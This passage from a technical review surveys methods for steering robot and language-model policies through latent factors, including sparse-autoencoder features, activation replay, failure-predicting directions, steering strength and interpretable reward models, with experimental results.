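If a feature has a value of 4, setting α to 1.5 adds 2d to the activations, and setting α to 0 subtracts 4d. The rest of h is left unchanged because replacing h with its reconstruction ĥ can ruin the policy even when ĥ looks accurate. In one layer of OpenVLA, the autoencoder captured 99.9% of the variation in the activations, but the robot never succeeded when ĥ replaced h.

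Jin and colleagues set the highest-ranked features to zero, one at a time, on simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. They also did this with randomly chosen features. The ranges cover four layers:

| Part of the policy | Success without edits | Top-ranked feature removed | Random feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision and language | about 97% | 94.2–96.0% | 95.8–96.3% |
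| π0.5, movement | 96.4% | 0.0–15.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

In OpenVLA, the ranking identified features that matter for task success. Removing features with high average activity during the tasks had much less effect, lowering success only to 63.5%. In the part of π0.5 that generates movement, removing almost any highly ranked feature made the robot fail, whichever ranking the researchers used. Features selected for one task were about equally important to others, which suggests that many of them contribute to movement generally and do not represent particular events.

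A lower success rate shows that the policy needs a feature, but not what the feature means or how to use it for steering. To find out, Jin and colleagues amplified features in the movement part of π0.5 and measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. They tried three ranked and three random features on each of two tasks. Setting α to 1.5 for one feature raised the lift by 6.1 cm in the first task, and another feature raised it by 7.2 cm in the second. The robot completed all 30 of these runs in the first task and all 20 in the second. But the useful feature in the first task was one of the random ones, so the ranking does not reliably identify features people can steer with.

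Researchers prompted π0.5 to move a physical arm towards either red or yellow chips. Suppressing features near the end of the network left the arm farther from the chips it was supposed to approach. They could not reliably control which colour the arm went to, and they limited the strength of their edits because a strong edit could make the arm move dangerously.

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) start instead from the features' activity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, they found features for basic movements, meanings and training episodes that the policy had memorised. Fine-tuning a policy on a small set of robot demonstrations produced more memorisation, while larger and more varied data favoured general features. They used steering to confirm that selected features affect the robot. According to Grant and colleagues, these tests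 included a physical robot, on which steering features changed the object π0.5 chose when it had no instruction.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses four of Swann and colleagues' statistics to sort features from several models: the share of runs in which a feature is active, how often it switches on, how long it stays on and how strongly it activates. A classifier learns from features that people have checked by hand and labels the rest. These statistics can help researchers choose what to test, but by themselves they don't show what happens when someone changes a feature.

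### Replaying one task during another

Editing one feature at a time can also miss information that the network spreads over many features. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature made no difference in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations they tried, depending on the model, so they replaced much larger patterns of activity.

Researchers recorded a policy's activations during one task. They then ran the policy on a task with a different scene and instruction, and at every step replaced activations in the part that generates movement with the recorded ones. In simulation, π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 runs. SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 followed it only 52.1% and 57.0% of the time. Random changes of the same size to the activations did no better than chance.

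Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a physical robot arm. One task was to put a plush toy in a bowl, and the other was to stack a grey block on a blue one.

| Activations written in | Stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
| From the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| None | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random, same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

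This is strong evidence that the activations determine what the robot does, although it covers only one pair of tasks. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm reached for the old position and closed on empty air, or picked up another block if one was there. Without the recorded activations, the arm went to the object's new position.

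The activations made the robot go to a particular place and close its gripper. Because they were recorded while the robot picked up an object, someone could easily have labelled them "pick up the toy". As with the cheese and the corner, the object and its position had coincided during the recording, so researchers could only tell them apart by moving the object.

### Directions from successes and failures

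A steering vector does not require a dictionary of features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes directions for speed and movement that changed the behaviour of two policies, in simulation and on a physical arm. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) study the two conditions for a readable factor separately. They first estimate a property from the activations with a linear function, then adjust the activations to change it.

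Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, used steering to make π0.5 succeed more often in unfamiliar conditions, such as a new background or objects in swapped positions. For each task, they recorded up to ten successful and ten failed runs. They then trained linear classifiers to predict failure from the activations:

P(failure) = σ(w · r + b)

Here r is a list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is the same function as in the takeover method of Cai and colleagues. The classifiers' weights provide the steering directions. In each layer, the researchers edited the position whose classifier best distinguished success from failure on runs it had not trained on:

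new r = r + s × α × (‖r‖ / ‖w‖) × w

The lengths ‖r‖ and ‖w‖ scale the edit to the size of the activations, so an α of 0.1 adds a vector one tenth as long as r. The sign s is +1 or −1.

Lei and colleagues used +1 for six of 15 simulated tasks and for both tasks on a physical robot, even though +1 increases the classifier's predicted probability of failure at that point in the network. Some of the largest improvements were on these tasks, including a rise in success rate from 39.3% to 90.0% for putting a can of soup in a basket. The directions are useful, but they clearly don't represent "success" or "failure". Lei and colleagues warn that a direction can predict an outcome without causing it, and they choose the sign by trial.

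Across the 15 simulated tasks, average success rose from 44.4% to 66.2%, with 150 runs per task. Twelve tasks improved, two got slightly worse and one stayed the same. A random direction gave 44.0%, so the improvement depended on which direction was used. The researchers chose tasks on which π0.5 already succeeded in roughly 10% to 85% of runs, because they needed examples of both success and failure. The results therefore don't show whether the method helps with tasks the robot can never do.

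The physical robot succeeded more often on both tasks:

| Task | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a memory module from a motherboard | 12 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Pull out a USB connector | 6 of 50 | 16 of 50 |

To get these gains in simulation, Lei and colleagues tried five strengths on each task, with 20 runs per strength. These 100 runs per task were in addition to those they recorded for the classifiers. They did not test whether further training on the same runs would have helped more.

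They compared steering with a method that leaves the activations unchanged, which generated 16 possible movements at each step and chose the one a classifier rated most likely to succeed. This raised average success to 58.6% and beat steering on seven of the 15 tasks, but each decision took about eight times as long. Steering along the difference between average activations in successful and failed runs reached 62.6%.

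A vector for one task can help with another if the robot fails for the same reason in both. When Lei and colleagues transferred a vector between two versions of a task in which the robot often gripped a bowl badly, success rose from 62% to 86%. In one version of the soup task, the robot confused the soup with butter, and in another it confused the soup with salad dressing. Transferring the vector between these versions reduced success to 46%. Someone who knew only that the vector had helped the robot pick up soup would not have expected this drop.

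### Measuring the response to a change in training

These methods all examine a finished policy by changing its activations. Another approach is to find which parts of the network would respond if its training changed slightly. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced susceptibility, a measure of this response in language models. The name is borrowed by analogy from physics, where it can describe how strongly a material magnetises in a weak magnetic field.

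To calculate it, researchers sample many slightly different versions of the network's weights, favouring those that fit the training data well. They average a quantity that belongs to one component, such as a layer, and work out how this average would change with a very small change in the mix of data:

susceptibility = change in the component's average / change in the data

In a language model with 3 million weights, different components had recognisably different susceptibilities, and the pattern of these susceptibilities separated groups of components whose functions were already known. The result depends on how well the sampling works, and the effect of the sampling settings is still poorly understood.

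*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proposes extending the measure to reinforcement learning by varying the reward or the agent's starting situations. For the maze network, for example, researchers could slightly increase the share of mazes with the cheese away from the corner and calculate which layers respond most. The paper suggests this as future research and gives no experimental results for it. The extended measure would not identify which activation to set in a running agent, though it might narrow the search.

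## Where control through latent factors fails

People who steer with a latent factor usually assume that it represents one thing, that changing it changes behaviour, and that a bigger change produces more of the same effect. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, even for a factor that looked convincing at first.

### Why independent factors can still be mixtures

The β-VAE and similar methods look for independent factors in unlabeled data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this cannot work in general. Whatever independent factors produced the data, infinitely many other sets of independent factors could have produced exactly the same data, with each factor in these sets mixing all the original ones. An algorithm given only the data cannot determine which set is the real one.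 *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that this remains true with unlimited data.

Suppose that a robot's leg spread, z₁, and its body height, z₂, vary independently, each with a standard normal distribution. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new factors:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

Each new factor has a mean of 0 and a variance of (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, like the old ones. The covariance of the new factors is (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, which makes these normal variables independent. On a graph, the robot's postures form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation. A decoder that receives u₁ and u₂ can undo the rotation and draw the same pictures, so both descriptions fit the data equally well. But raising u₁ by 1 raises leg spread and height by 0.71 each.

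The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation changes, such as uniform ones, but the proof for these needs another kind of transformation.

Unsupervised methods can still succeed if real data have structure that favours the intended factors and the method exploits it. To see how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of images, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random starts. The random start and the penalty strength seemed to matter more than the method. The researchers also found no reliable way to identify the networks that had separated the factors well without knowing the true factors.

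They found that in most of the methods, a stronger penalty made the noisy values z less correlated but made their means μ more correlated. This bears directly on the 2018 Half-Cheetah, because its policy takes the means as input and people set the means when they steer it.

Labels, actions and interventions can all supply information that the data lack. If people measured leg spread in some of the images, z₁ would match their measurements perfectly, while u₁ would have a correlation of only 0.71 with them. Actions help if each one changes a single property. A command that spreads the legs by 1 changes only z₁ in the original pair of factors, but changes both u₁ and u₂ by 0.71 in the rotated pair. An objective that ties each command to one factor therefore rules out the rotated pair. But if a command moves the whole body, the same objective will favour a factor that mixes several movements.

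Interventions after training can reveal that a factor mixes two properties. For example, someone who raises u₁ will see the legs spread and the body rise together. They may not need to retrain the network, because they can still control a property that has no factor of its own if they know how the factors mix. Raising u₁ and u₂ by 0.71 each spreads the legs by 1 and leaves the height unchanged. Finding the right combination is much harder when the mixing is not a simple rotation, because the combination then changes with the robot's posture.

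### Testing whether a factor affects behaviour

A factor can predict behaviour very well and be almost useless for changing it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods of detecting and steering concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma 2 language models. A linear classifier applied to the models' activations detected concepts with a score of 0.940, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but its weights scored only 0.098 out of 2 when used as a steering vector. Subtracting the average activations without a concept from the average with it gave a direction that detected the concept equally well (0.942) and steered better, though still badly (0.239).

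One reason steering along a classifier's weights can fail is that the weights also serve to cancel noise. Suppose one activation carries the concept plus some noise, and a second carries only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first activation, so its direction is (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) also changes the second activation, which doesn't carry the concept.

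Researchers can separate prediction from causation by changing the factor and comparing the result with changes that should not work. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, did this with language models that choose between calling an outside tool, asking for clarification, answering directly and declining. A classifier reads the activations for signs of a particular mistake, such as calling a tool when the model should decline. If it finds them, the program adds a vector meant to correct that mistake. On 548 test decisions by a model called Phi-3.5, the vector and its controls had these effects:

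| What the researchers added | Net change in correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The vector for the detected mistake | +55 |
| A random vector of the same size | +14 |
| The correct vector, reversed | +14 |
| The correct vector, in the wrong layer | +3 |
| The vector for a different mistake | −17 |

Random and reversed vectors probably helped because many of the decisions the classifier flags are already wrong, so any disturbance will fix some of them by chance. Comparing the correct vector only with no intervention would have exaggerated how much its direction matters. Li and Li ran three further tests with every setting fixed in advance, and the correct direction beat all 59 random ones in each test.

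An intervention with a net gain can also introduce many new errors. The classifier flagged 93 of Phi-3.5's correct decisions, and the vector made 52 of them wrong. Since the net gain was 55, it must have corrected 107 others. On Qwen3-8B, the intervention changed about 60% of 87 mistaken tool calls, but roughly a quarter of the changed decisions became a different mistake. Li and Li also found that classifiers worked about equally well across the middle layers, while steering was much less effective in some of them.

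These controls show whether a direction affects behavior, but not what it represents. The activations that Grant and colleagues replayed in a robot arm passed a similar test, even though they represented a place rather than the act of picking up a toy.

Prediction is still a useful first filter for choosing features to steer with. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched sparse-autoencoder features to the topic tags of posts on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Features that matched a tag well usually pushed the model's writing towards that topic too, even when they skipped a step that checked whether features affected the output. They had to steer with the features to establish this.

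Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability papers often do not explain the step from an observed effect to a causal explanation. None of the ten papers they audited had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims. Five treated a measure of success, such as the effect of removing a component, as if it established the proposed mechanism, and three did so partly. They chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts do not show how common the problem is.

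Their second audit covered 30 papers and again found no such section. This adds little evidence because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, which would not show a section of the main text.

The gaps Lin and Liu identify are more useful than their counts. If steering with a sparse-autoencoder feature changes behaviour, the feature matters, but the network may not use it as a basic unit. They cite a 2025 study by Patrick Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. If removing a component has no effect, the network may have spread the same information over several others. An edit can also work through a pathway the network does not normally use.

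*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist and a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation includes evidence for each item. The tool could catch a missing control, but it does not rerun the experiment.

### How strongly to steer

Even a direction with a proven effect may help only within a limited range of strengths. The robot policy π0.5 starts from random noise and refines it into a movement over a few steps. Small parts of the network, the timestep modules, receive only the current step as input and output vectors that adjust the activations in every layer. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, examined how reinforcement learning in simulation changes one of these, the shift vector. They then added the change to the policy as it had been before this training:

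new shift = old shift + α × (shift after training − old shift)

The table gives success rates on five sets of simulated tasks, with the best strength in bold.

| Tasks | Unsteered | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Goal | 82.8% | **88.2%** | 84.4% | 79.8% | 73.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 95.4% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 98.0% | **98.8%** |
| LIBERO Spatial | 85.0% | 86.4% | **92.0%** | 90.0% | 90.2% |
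| ManiSkill | 42.2% | 48.4% | 55.3% | 57.5% | **63.8%** |
| MetaWorld | 42.8% | 56.4% | **59.4%** | 58.6% | 57.2% |

A strength of 1 applies the shift vector exactly as training produced it. A strength of 0.5 worked better on LIBERO Goal and 2 worked better on LIBERO Object, presumably because the rest of the network had not changed along with the vector. A developer who chose 2 because it was best for LIBERO Object would have made the robot perform worse on LIBERO Goal than it did without steering. The best strengths for LIBERO Object and ManiSkill may be above 2, the highest strength that Oh and colleagues tried.

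These directions come from what training changed in response to rewards in a simulator, not from human labels, so they are probably better than most directions people could estimate from a few labelled examples. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas, 2025) found that vectors made from more data tolerated stronger steering. Across 50 behaviours in language models, including personality traits and impersonations of public figures, the intended trait became more pronounced and then less so as steering strength increased.

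Strong steering probably fails because later layers learned to handle activations within a certain range, and a strong push moves them outside it, as the 2018 sweeps may have done. In AxBench, stronger steering always made answers less relevant to the user's instruction, even in layers where it kept making the concept more prominent. The most useful strength can therefore be well below the one with the largest effect.

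Adjusting the steering strength to the situation can avoid some of this harm. Oh and colleagues used a classifier to predict success from the activations. When the activations departed from their average in successful runs, the program moved them back to that average and no further. For policies that had already finished reinforcement learning, this raised the success rate by 2.0 to 4.0 percentage points on all five sets of tasks, including from 90.7% to 94.7% on LIBERO Goal. Moving the activations by the same amount in random directions changed the success rate by between −2.6 and +0.5 points. The gains are small, and the method needs recorded runs with known outcomes, but it doesn't require one fixed strength for every moment.

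### What steering can add to a policy

A latent intervention leaves the weights unchanged, so it can only produce behaviour that the existing network can generate from some set of activations. This limit is weak in theory. If a policy's last layer turns 64 activations into six torques, someone who could set all 64 at every moment could produce almost any movement the robot's body allows, but they would be controlling the robot themselves instead of steering the policy.

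In practice, people set a few factors and hold them for a while, so the network still produces most of the movement from what it has learned. Setting factors can produce behaviour that training never rewarded, such as the backflips of the Half-Cheetah and Cassie, but it cannot supply information the policy does not receive. The four-legged robot in the forest therefore still needed a person to watch for trees.

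Oh and colleagues' experiments had another purpose, but they also give a rough idea of how much steering can replace training. With the best of the four strengths for each set of tasks, steering recovered between 46% and 90% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. It recovered 90% on LIBERO Object, where training had added only 3.8 percentage points, and 46% on ManiSkill, where training had added 46.9 points.

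The part that steering missed was not necessarily a new skill. In another experiment, the researchers kept the trained timestep modules but restored the attention and feed-forward layers, which make up most of π0.5's movement generator, to their weights from before reinforcement learning. The success rate on ManiSkill was 87.5%, compared with 89.1% for the fully trained policy and 42.2% before reinforcement learning. On MetaWorld it was 69.6%, slightly above the fully trained policy's 69.2%.

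The timestep modules make the same adjustment whatever the robot sees or is told to do. Much of what π0.5 gained from reinforcement learning was therefore a fixed adjustment to a network that already had most of the necessary skills. Anyone who knew the right vectors could make the same adjustment as a latent intervention. But with five refinement steps, these vectors contain about 550,000 numbers, and Oh and colleagues knew them only because they had the trained policy. For π0.5, the difficulty of finding the right intervention seems to be a bigger obstacle than the limits of the network's skills.

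Results for another robot policy, GR00T N1.5, were quite different. Training raised its success on LIBERO tasks from 54.4% to 90.3%, but the trained timestep modules alone reached only 61.3%. Most of the improvement came from changes elsewhere in the network, which a fixed adjustment of this kind could not reproduce.

### Choosing a setting

A user can know what each latent factor does and still not know where to set it. A simulated driver with four factors, each with five levels, has 625 possible combinations. A cautious combination may suit a street outside a school but be dangerous on a motorway, where a slow car obstructs the others.

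Oh and colleagues could find the best steering strength because a simulator counted successes, and Li and Li had correct answers to their test questions. Someone who wants a robot to move gracefully has no success count or correct answers to use in choosing the strength.

Adjusting a control until the result looks right can be easier than describing the goal in advance. But a person who steers this way is still judging behaviour, so they can miss the same things as someone who compares clips.

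### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

Language models offer the most systematic comparisons between latent interventions and other ways to steer. In AxBench, a model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working a given concept into its answer. Another language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score was

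score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is 0 if any rating is 0, so an answer full of references to the Golden Gate Bridge scores 0 if it ignores the instruction.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (three methods) | 0.615–0.741 |
| Steering direction trained to detect and steer together | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

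Fine-tuning here means further training on answers that contained the concept. Prompting worked much better on the larger model, scoring about 1.07 compared with 0.70 to 0.73 on the smaller one. The best steering direction did not improve in the same way.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) later narrowed prompting's lead substantially in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* by training interventions with an objective based on preferences between answers. When used to suppress a concept, their interventions also withstood adversarial prompts that defeated ordinary prompting, which is an advantage when users may try to override the developer's instructions.

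Jørgensen and Hansen attributed part of the sparse autoencoders' poor result to inaccurate labels. When they used features they had matched to Stack Exchange tags, steering did almost as well as one of the fine-tuning methods but still worse than prompting. Better labels do not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers kept only features that matched a tag well, and prompting also scored higher on these topics. They describe steering as "controlled damage", useful for checking what a feature means but less useful in a finished product.

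*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) imitates a prompt's effect on the activations by varying the strength of the intervention from token to token. This method compared favourably with prompting on AxBench, but prompting remained better for complex instructions.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and, unlike AxBench, also measured what steering does to a model's knowledge, mathematics and safety. No method that steers through activations expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without greater side effects overall. A version of the method from *Steer Like the LLM* raised the concept rating by 1.30 points on the larger model, but caused an average loss of 0.12 on the normalised side-effect measures. With instructions in languages other than English, steering often still introduced the concept, but the answers became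 less relevant and less fluent.

Prompting's lead probably does not carry over to most reinforcement learning agents. It has an advantage in language models because developers train them to follow instructions. The Half-Cheetah takes only a list of numbers as input, so it cannot be prompted. Robot policies such as π0.5 accept instructions, but Grant and colleagues found that they do not always follow them.

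Further training is a more relevant alternative to steering for agents, and the evidence favours it. In Oh and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning did better than the best steering of the original π0.5 on all five sets of tasks. But it required far more simulated practice than steering does when a good direction is already known. The adaptive steering results suggest that the two methods can be combined, since steering improved policies after their training had finished.

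Side effects of steering may matter more for agents than for language models that write a single answer, because an agent acts many times and each action affects what it faces next. If steering causes a serious mistake in 1% of steps, and these mistakes are independent, only about 37% of 100-step runs will avoid one. People rating short answers could miss a fault that rare.

### When only behaviour is visible

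All of these interventions require access to the network's activations while it runs, and permission to change them. Wu, Arora and colleagues note that their evaluations depend on "access to and control over" a model's representations.

An outsider also cannot run the tests that show whether a factor affects behaviour or merely predicts it. If a manufacturer advertises a "safety" setting, a buyer who can operate it can test what it does in the situations they think to try. But they cannot compare it with a random direction of the same size, look for the strength at which it starts to do harm, or check whether it works as the manufacturer claims.

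## Giving feedback on latent factors instead of raw behaviour

People can set a robot's latent factors by comparing runs, much as they compare clips in preference feedback. The robot runs once with each of two settings, a person picks the better run, and a program uses that choice to select the next two settings. The person's judgements define the goal by selecting among the behaviours that the factors make possible.

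### Choosing among 64 settings

If the Half-Cheetah has factors for leg spread, body height and stride length, each with four levels, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible settings. Each choice between two runs provides at most one bit of information, so finding the best setting takes at least six error-free choices (2⁶ = 64).

Six answers are enough only if the person's preferences have a simple structure. Suppose they have a favourite level of each factor, prefer levels closer to it, and judge each factor separately. If they prefer level 2 of leg spread to level 3, their favourite must be 1 or 2, and comparing those two shows which. Two answers for each of the three factors make six. If the preferences follow no pattern, each answer rules out only the setting that lost, and finding the best of 64 settings takes 63 answers.

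Most of the saving therefore depends on each factor changing only one property. If increasing leg spread also lowered the body, the person might reject a wide stance only because the body was too low, and the search would discard leg spreads they would have liked.

Mistakes raise the number of answers. If the person answers wrongly 10% of the time, six answers lead to the best setting only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Asking each question three times and following the majority raises this to 84%, if the mistakes are independent, but can take 18 answers. Some methods need fewer, but there is a limit. An answer with a 10% chance of error carries at most

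1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.53 bits

so reliably identifying one of 64 settings takes more than 6 / 0.53, or about 11 answers, on average.

More answers don't help if none of the 64 settings produces the behaviour a person wants. Someone who wants a backflip will still end up with a setting, perhaps one that produces a high jump, because every comparison has a winner. They need a way to reject both runs, and the developer then has to add a factor or train the policy further. A fourth factor with four levels would raise the number of settings to 256 and the minimum number of answers to eight.

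These counts cannot be measured against the 900 comparisons behind the 2017 backflip. The Hopper learned a new skill from those comparisons, and the reward model had to pick out one reward function from a practically unlimited range. With the six answers, a person only chooses among behaviours that the Half-Cheetah's policy can already produce. Six is also a theoretical minimum, whereas the researchers actually used 900 comparisons.

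In *Generative Model of Policies*, Bolla Di Lorenzo and Imai propose using human feedback to search a learned latent space of policies for new behaviours. Their abstract reports no comparison with ordinary feedback. Other researchers have attached readable factors to descriptions of policies, to reward models or to the feedback itself.

### Preferences over the features of a policy

In *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask users to compare whole policies and use these comparisons to learn which policy features matter to the users. The policies are decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the state, so people can already read them.

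The researchers used two simple tasks. In CartPole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. In PotholeWorld, it changes lanes to avoid potholes. Four features describe each tree: the reward it earns, its depth, its number of end points (leaves), and whether it tests a particular part of the state (in CartPole) or takes a particular action (in PotholeWorld). A user's utility for a tree is

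v = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + θ₃f₃ + θ₄f₄

where each f is a feature and each θ is the weight the user gives it.

Suppose a user gives reward a weight of 0.75 and simplicity a weight of 0.25, with both features on a scale from 0 to 1. Tree A scores 0.9 for reward and 0.4 for simplicity, so its utility is 0.775. Tree B scores 0.8 and 0.9, so its utility is 0.825. The user prefers B even though A earns more reward.

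The method estimates the weights and searches for better trees at the same time:

1. A program copies a trained expert policy into many trees of different depths.
2. It sets aside any tree that another tree matches or beats on every feature, because choosing between two such trees reveals little about trade-offs.
3. It shows the user the pair for which the two possible answers would change its estimates of the weights most differently.
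4. It uses the answer to update three separate estimates of the weights.
5. For each estimate, an evolutionary search swaps branches between promising trees, alters some at random and favours those with the highest estimated utility.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the questions run out, and the three estimates then vote on the final tree.

The experiments used simulated users. Milani and colleagues tried 35 sets of weights, with three runs for each, and allowed 20 comparisons in CartPole and 40 in PotholeWorld. They scored each final tree from 0 to 1, where 1 is roughly the best utility the search can reach when it knows the user's true weights.

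| Version of the method | PotholeWorld | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Random pairs of trees in step 3 | 0.971 | 0.988 |
| No new trees | 0.935 | 0.887 |
| All questions first, new trees afterwards | 0.716 | 0.986 |

Choosing the questions carefully made almost no difference. Creating new trees helped in both tasks, but in PotholeWorld it did harm when the search began only after the last question. The first trees in that task were poor, so comparing them gave inaccurate weights, which the search then optimised for. The *Pong* agent that rallied endlessly had a similar problem.

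The study compared the combination with feedback alone. With feedback alone, the user compares the current favourite with a random tree, and the winner becomes the new favourite. This method estimates no weights, so it cannot design new trees to suit the user. It did worse than the full method in both tasks, but took about one minute per run, compared with about five for the full method.

The simulated users made the task easier than real users would, because they cared about exactly the four features that the program measured and their utility was always a weighted sum. The researchers also report an advantage at three levels of noise, but the labels for these levels appear to be reversed. They call a setting of 10 easy and 50 hard, but under their formula a higher setting makes answers more reliable. If two trees differ in utility by 0.1, the user picks the better one 73% of the time at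 10 and 99% at 50.

The comparisons also did not teach the agent its task, since the first trees copied an expert that had trained on the programmed reward. An opaque network has no tree depth or leaves, so users would need to compare other features, such as the returns for speed and energy that organise some latent spaces of policies.

### Reward models that people can read

If people can read a reward model, they can check what it rewards before a policy trains on it, and perhaps change it.

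*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) describes an early version of this approach for aircraft. Expert pilots can recognise good handling but cannot always explain it, so the researchers learned a reward from comparisons of simulated flights. They represented the reward as a tree of readable rules, which could use 30 flight features they had chosen with engineers' help.

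They tested the method on three tasks, with a program in place of the pilot. In one task, an aircraft chases another that flies erratically, and the program preferred flights with a higher total of

reward = −(|distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × |roll| + penalty)

where the penalty is 100 below an altitude of 50 and zero otherwise. At a distance of 30, with a line-of-sight error of 0.2 and a roll of 0.1, the reward is −12.5 at a safe altitude and −112.5 below it. The learning algorithm received only the preferences and had to discover such rules itself. A tree can represent the penalty with a single test of whether the altitude is below 50.

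A reinforcement learning agent then trained on the tree's rewards. Bewley and colleagues found that trees were competitive with neural-network reward models, which also learn from comparisons. This experiment tests whether making the reward model readable reduces performance, but not whether people could improve the agent by editing a rule. In the main experiments, the program made no mistakes, although the researchers ran further tests with noisy answers.

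Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model for language models whose preferences people can edit. The reward is a weighted sum of a sparse autoencoder's features for the whole answer, of which about 0.3% can be active at once:

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

Another language model describes each feature based on the texts that activate it. One feature responds to calculations and programming, for example, and another to ethical considerations. Changing a feature's weight changes the reward by the feature's value times the change. If a feature has a value of 5 for an answer, raising its weight by 0.01 raises that answer's reward by 0.05. Answers that do not activate the feature keep their old reward.

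Zhang and colleagues changed the weights of some safety-related features. The scores of a target set of answers shifted substantially in the expected direction, while those of the original set hardly moved. The new scores would change a policy's behaviour only if someone trained the policy on them or used them to select among its outputs.

The researchers also report better performance than conventional reward models trained on preferences. In a later test on a different set of preferences, however, this design predicted 75.7% of choices correctly, compared with 83.5% for an ordinary reward model. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reports that test and presents another design.

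### Auditing specialised reward experts

Wang, Mu and colleagues use a reward model with several small scoring functions, called experts, and a router that decides how much each one counts for a given request:

r(x, y) = π₁(x) r₁(x, y) + … + π_K(x) r_K(x, y)

Here x is the request, y is the answer, π is an expert's share of the total and r is its score. In ordinary training, the router gives every expert nearly the same share, and the experts learn to behave almost identically. Wang and colleagues added three terms to the training objective that encourage the router to rely on few experts for each request, use all the experts over many requests, and keep their judgements uncorrelated.

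They audit the result in three steps, which check for coherence, correspondence and composability. An expert is coherent if the requests sent to it have something recognisable in common. Correspondence means the expert judges those requests better than the others do, and changing its share changes choices as its description predicts. The experts are composable if new combinations of them can represent preferences they did not learn in training.

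| | Conventional experts | Specialised experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top requests that belong to the expert's category | 60.8% | 84.8% |
| Expert's lead over the average in its category | −0.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 70.2% |
| Accuracy on new preferences after 50 examples | 53.5% | 72.1% |
| Gain from those examples | 9.6 points | 25.8 points |

The first three rows come from a test with four known categories, such as cooking and fiction. The last two come from models trained on other data, with 50 examples of a new preference used to adjust the router but not the experts. The comparison with feedback alone is fair because both designs had the same structure and received the same examples. Specialisation slightly reduced accuracy on general preferences but greatly improved adaptation to particular ones.

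In a separate test, the researchers changed the experts' shares by hand. For an attribute such as scientific rigour, they found the expert most associated with it and raised that expert's share. When the expert received the whole share, more than 60% of the choices that had been wrong without it became right. Raising the share of a randomly chosen expert also changed many choices, so part of the effect came from the experts being different.

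Because the router reads only the request, an expert's name, such as "competition mathematics", describes what the expert judges but not what it rewards in an answer. Wang and colleagues describe the experts whose shares grew most during adaptation as plausible matches for the new preferences. For factual accuracy, it was an expert on summarising a given text, which makes some sense. For innovativeness, it was an expert on questions with a factual error or an absurd premise, which is a surprising match.

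The researchers also trained policies on the adapted rewards. For creativity, they trained one policy on the adapted reward and another on the unadapted reward, both starting from the same small language model. A language model judged their answers to 200 requests, and the adapted policy won 53.0% of comparisons and lost 45.5%. For scientific rigour, the adapted policy won 52.0% and lost 44.5%.

These results come from trained policies, but the evidence is weak. If each request counts once, the creativity result is 106 wins to 91, and two equally good policies would differ by at least that much in roughly three of ten such tests. The scientific rigour result is about as uncertain. Both policies also learned from rewards with specialised experts, so the test does not show whether those experts made the adapted policy better than conventional ones would have.

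### When preferences reveal what a factor is worth

A reward model can give a factor the wrong weight even if its factors are perfectly readable. Suppose people judge answers by truthfulness, z₁, and by how well they follow instructions, z₂, and their true reward is

r = ¼z₁ + ¾z₂

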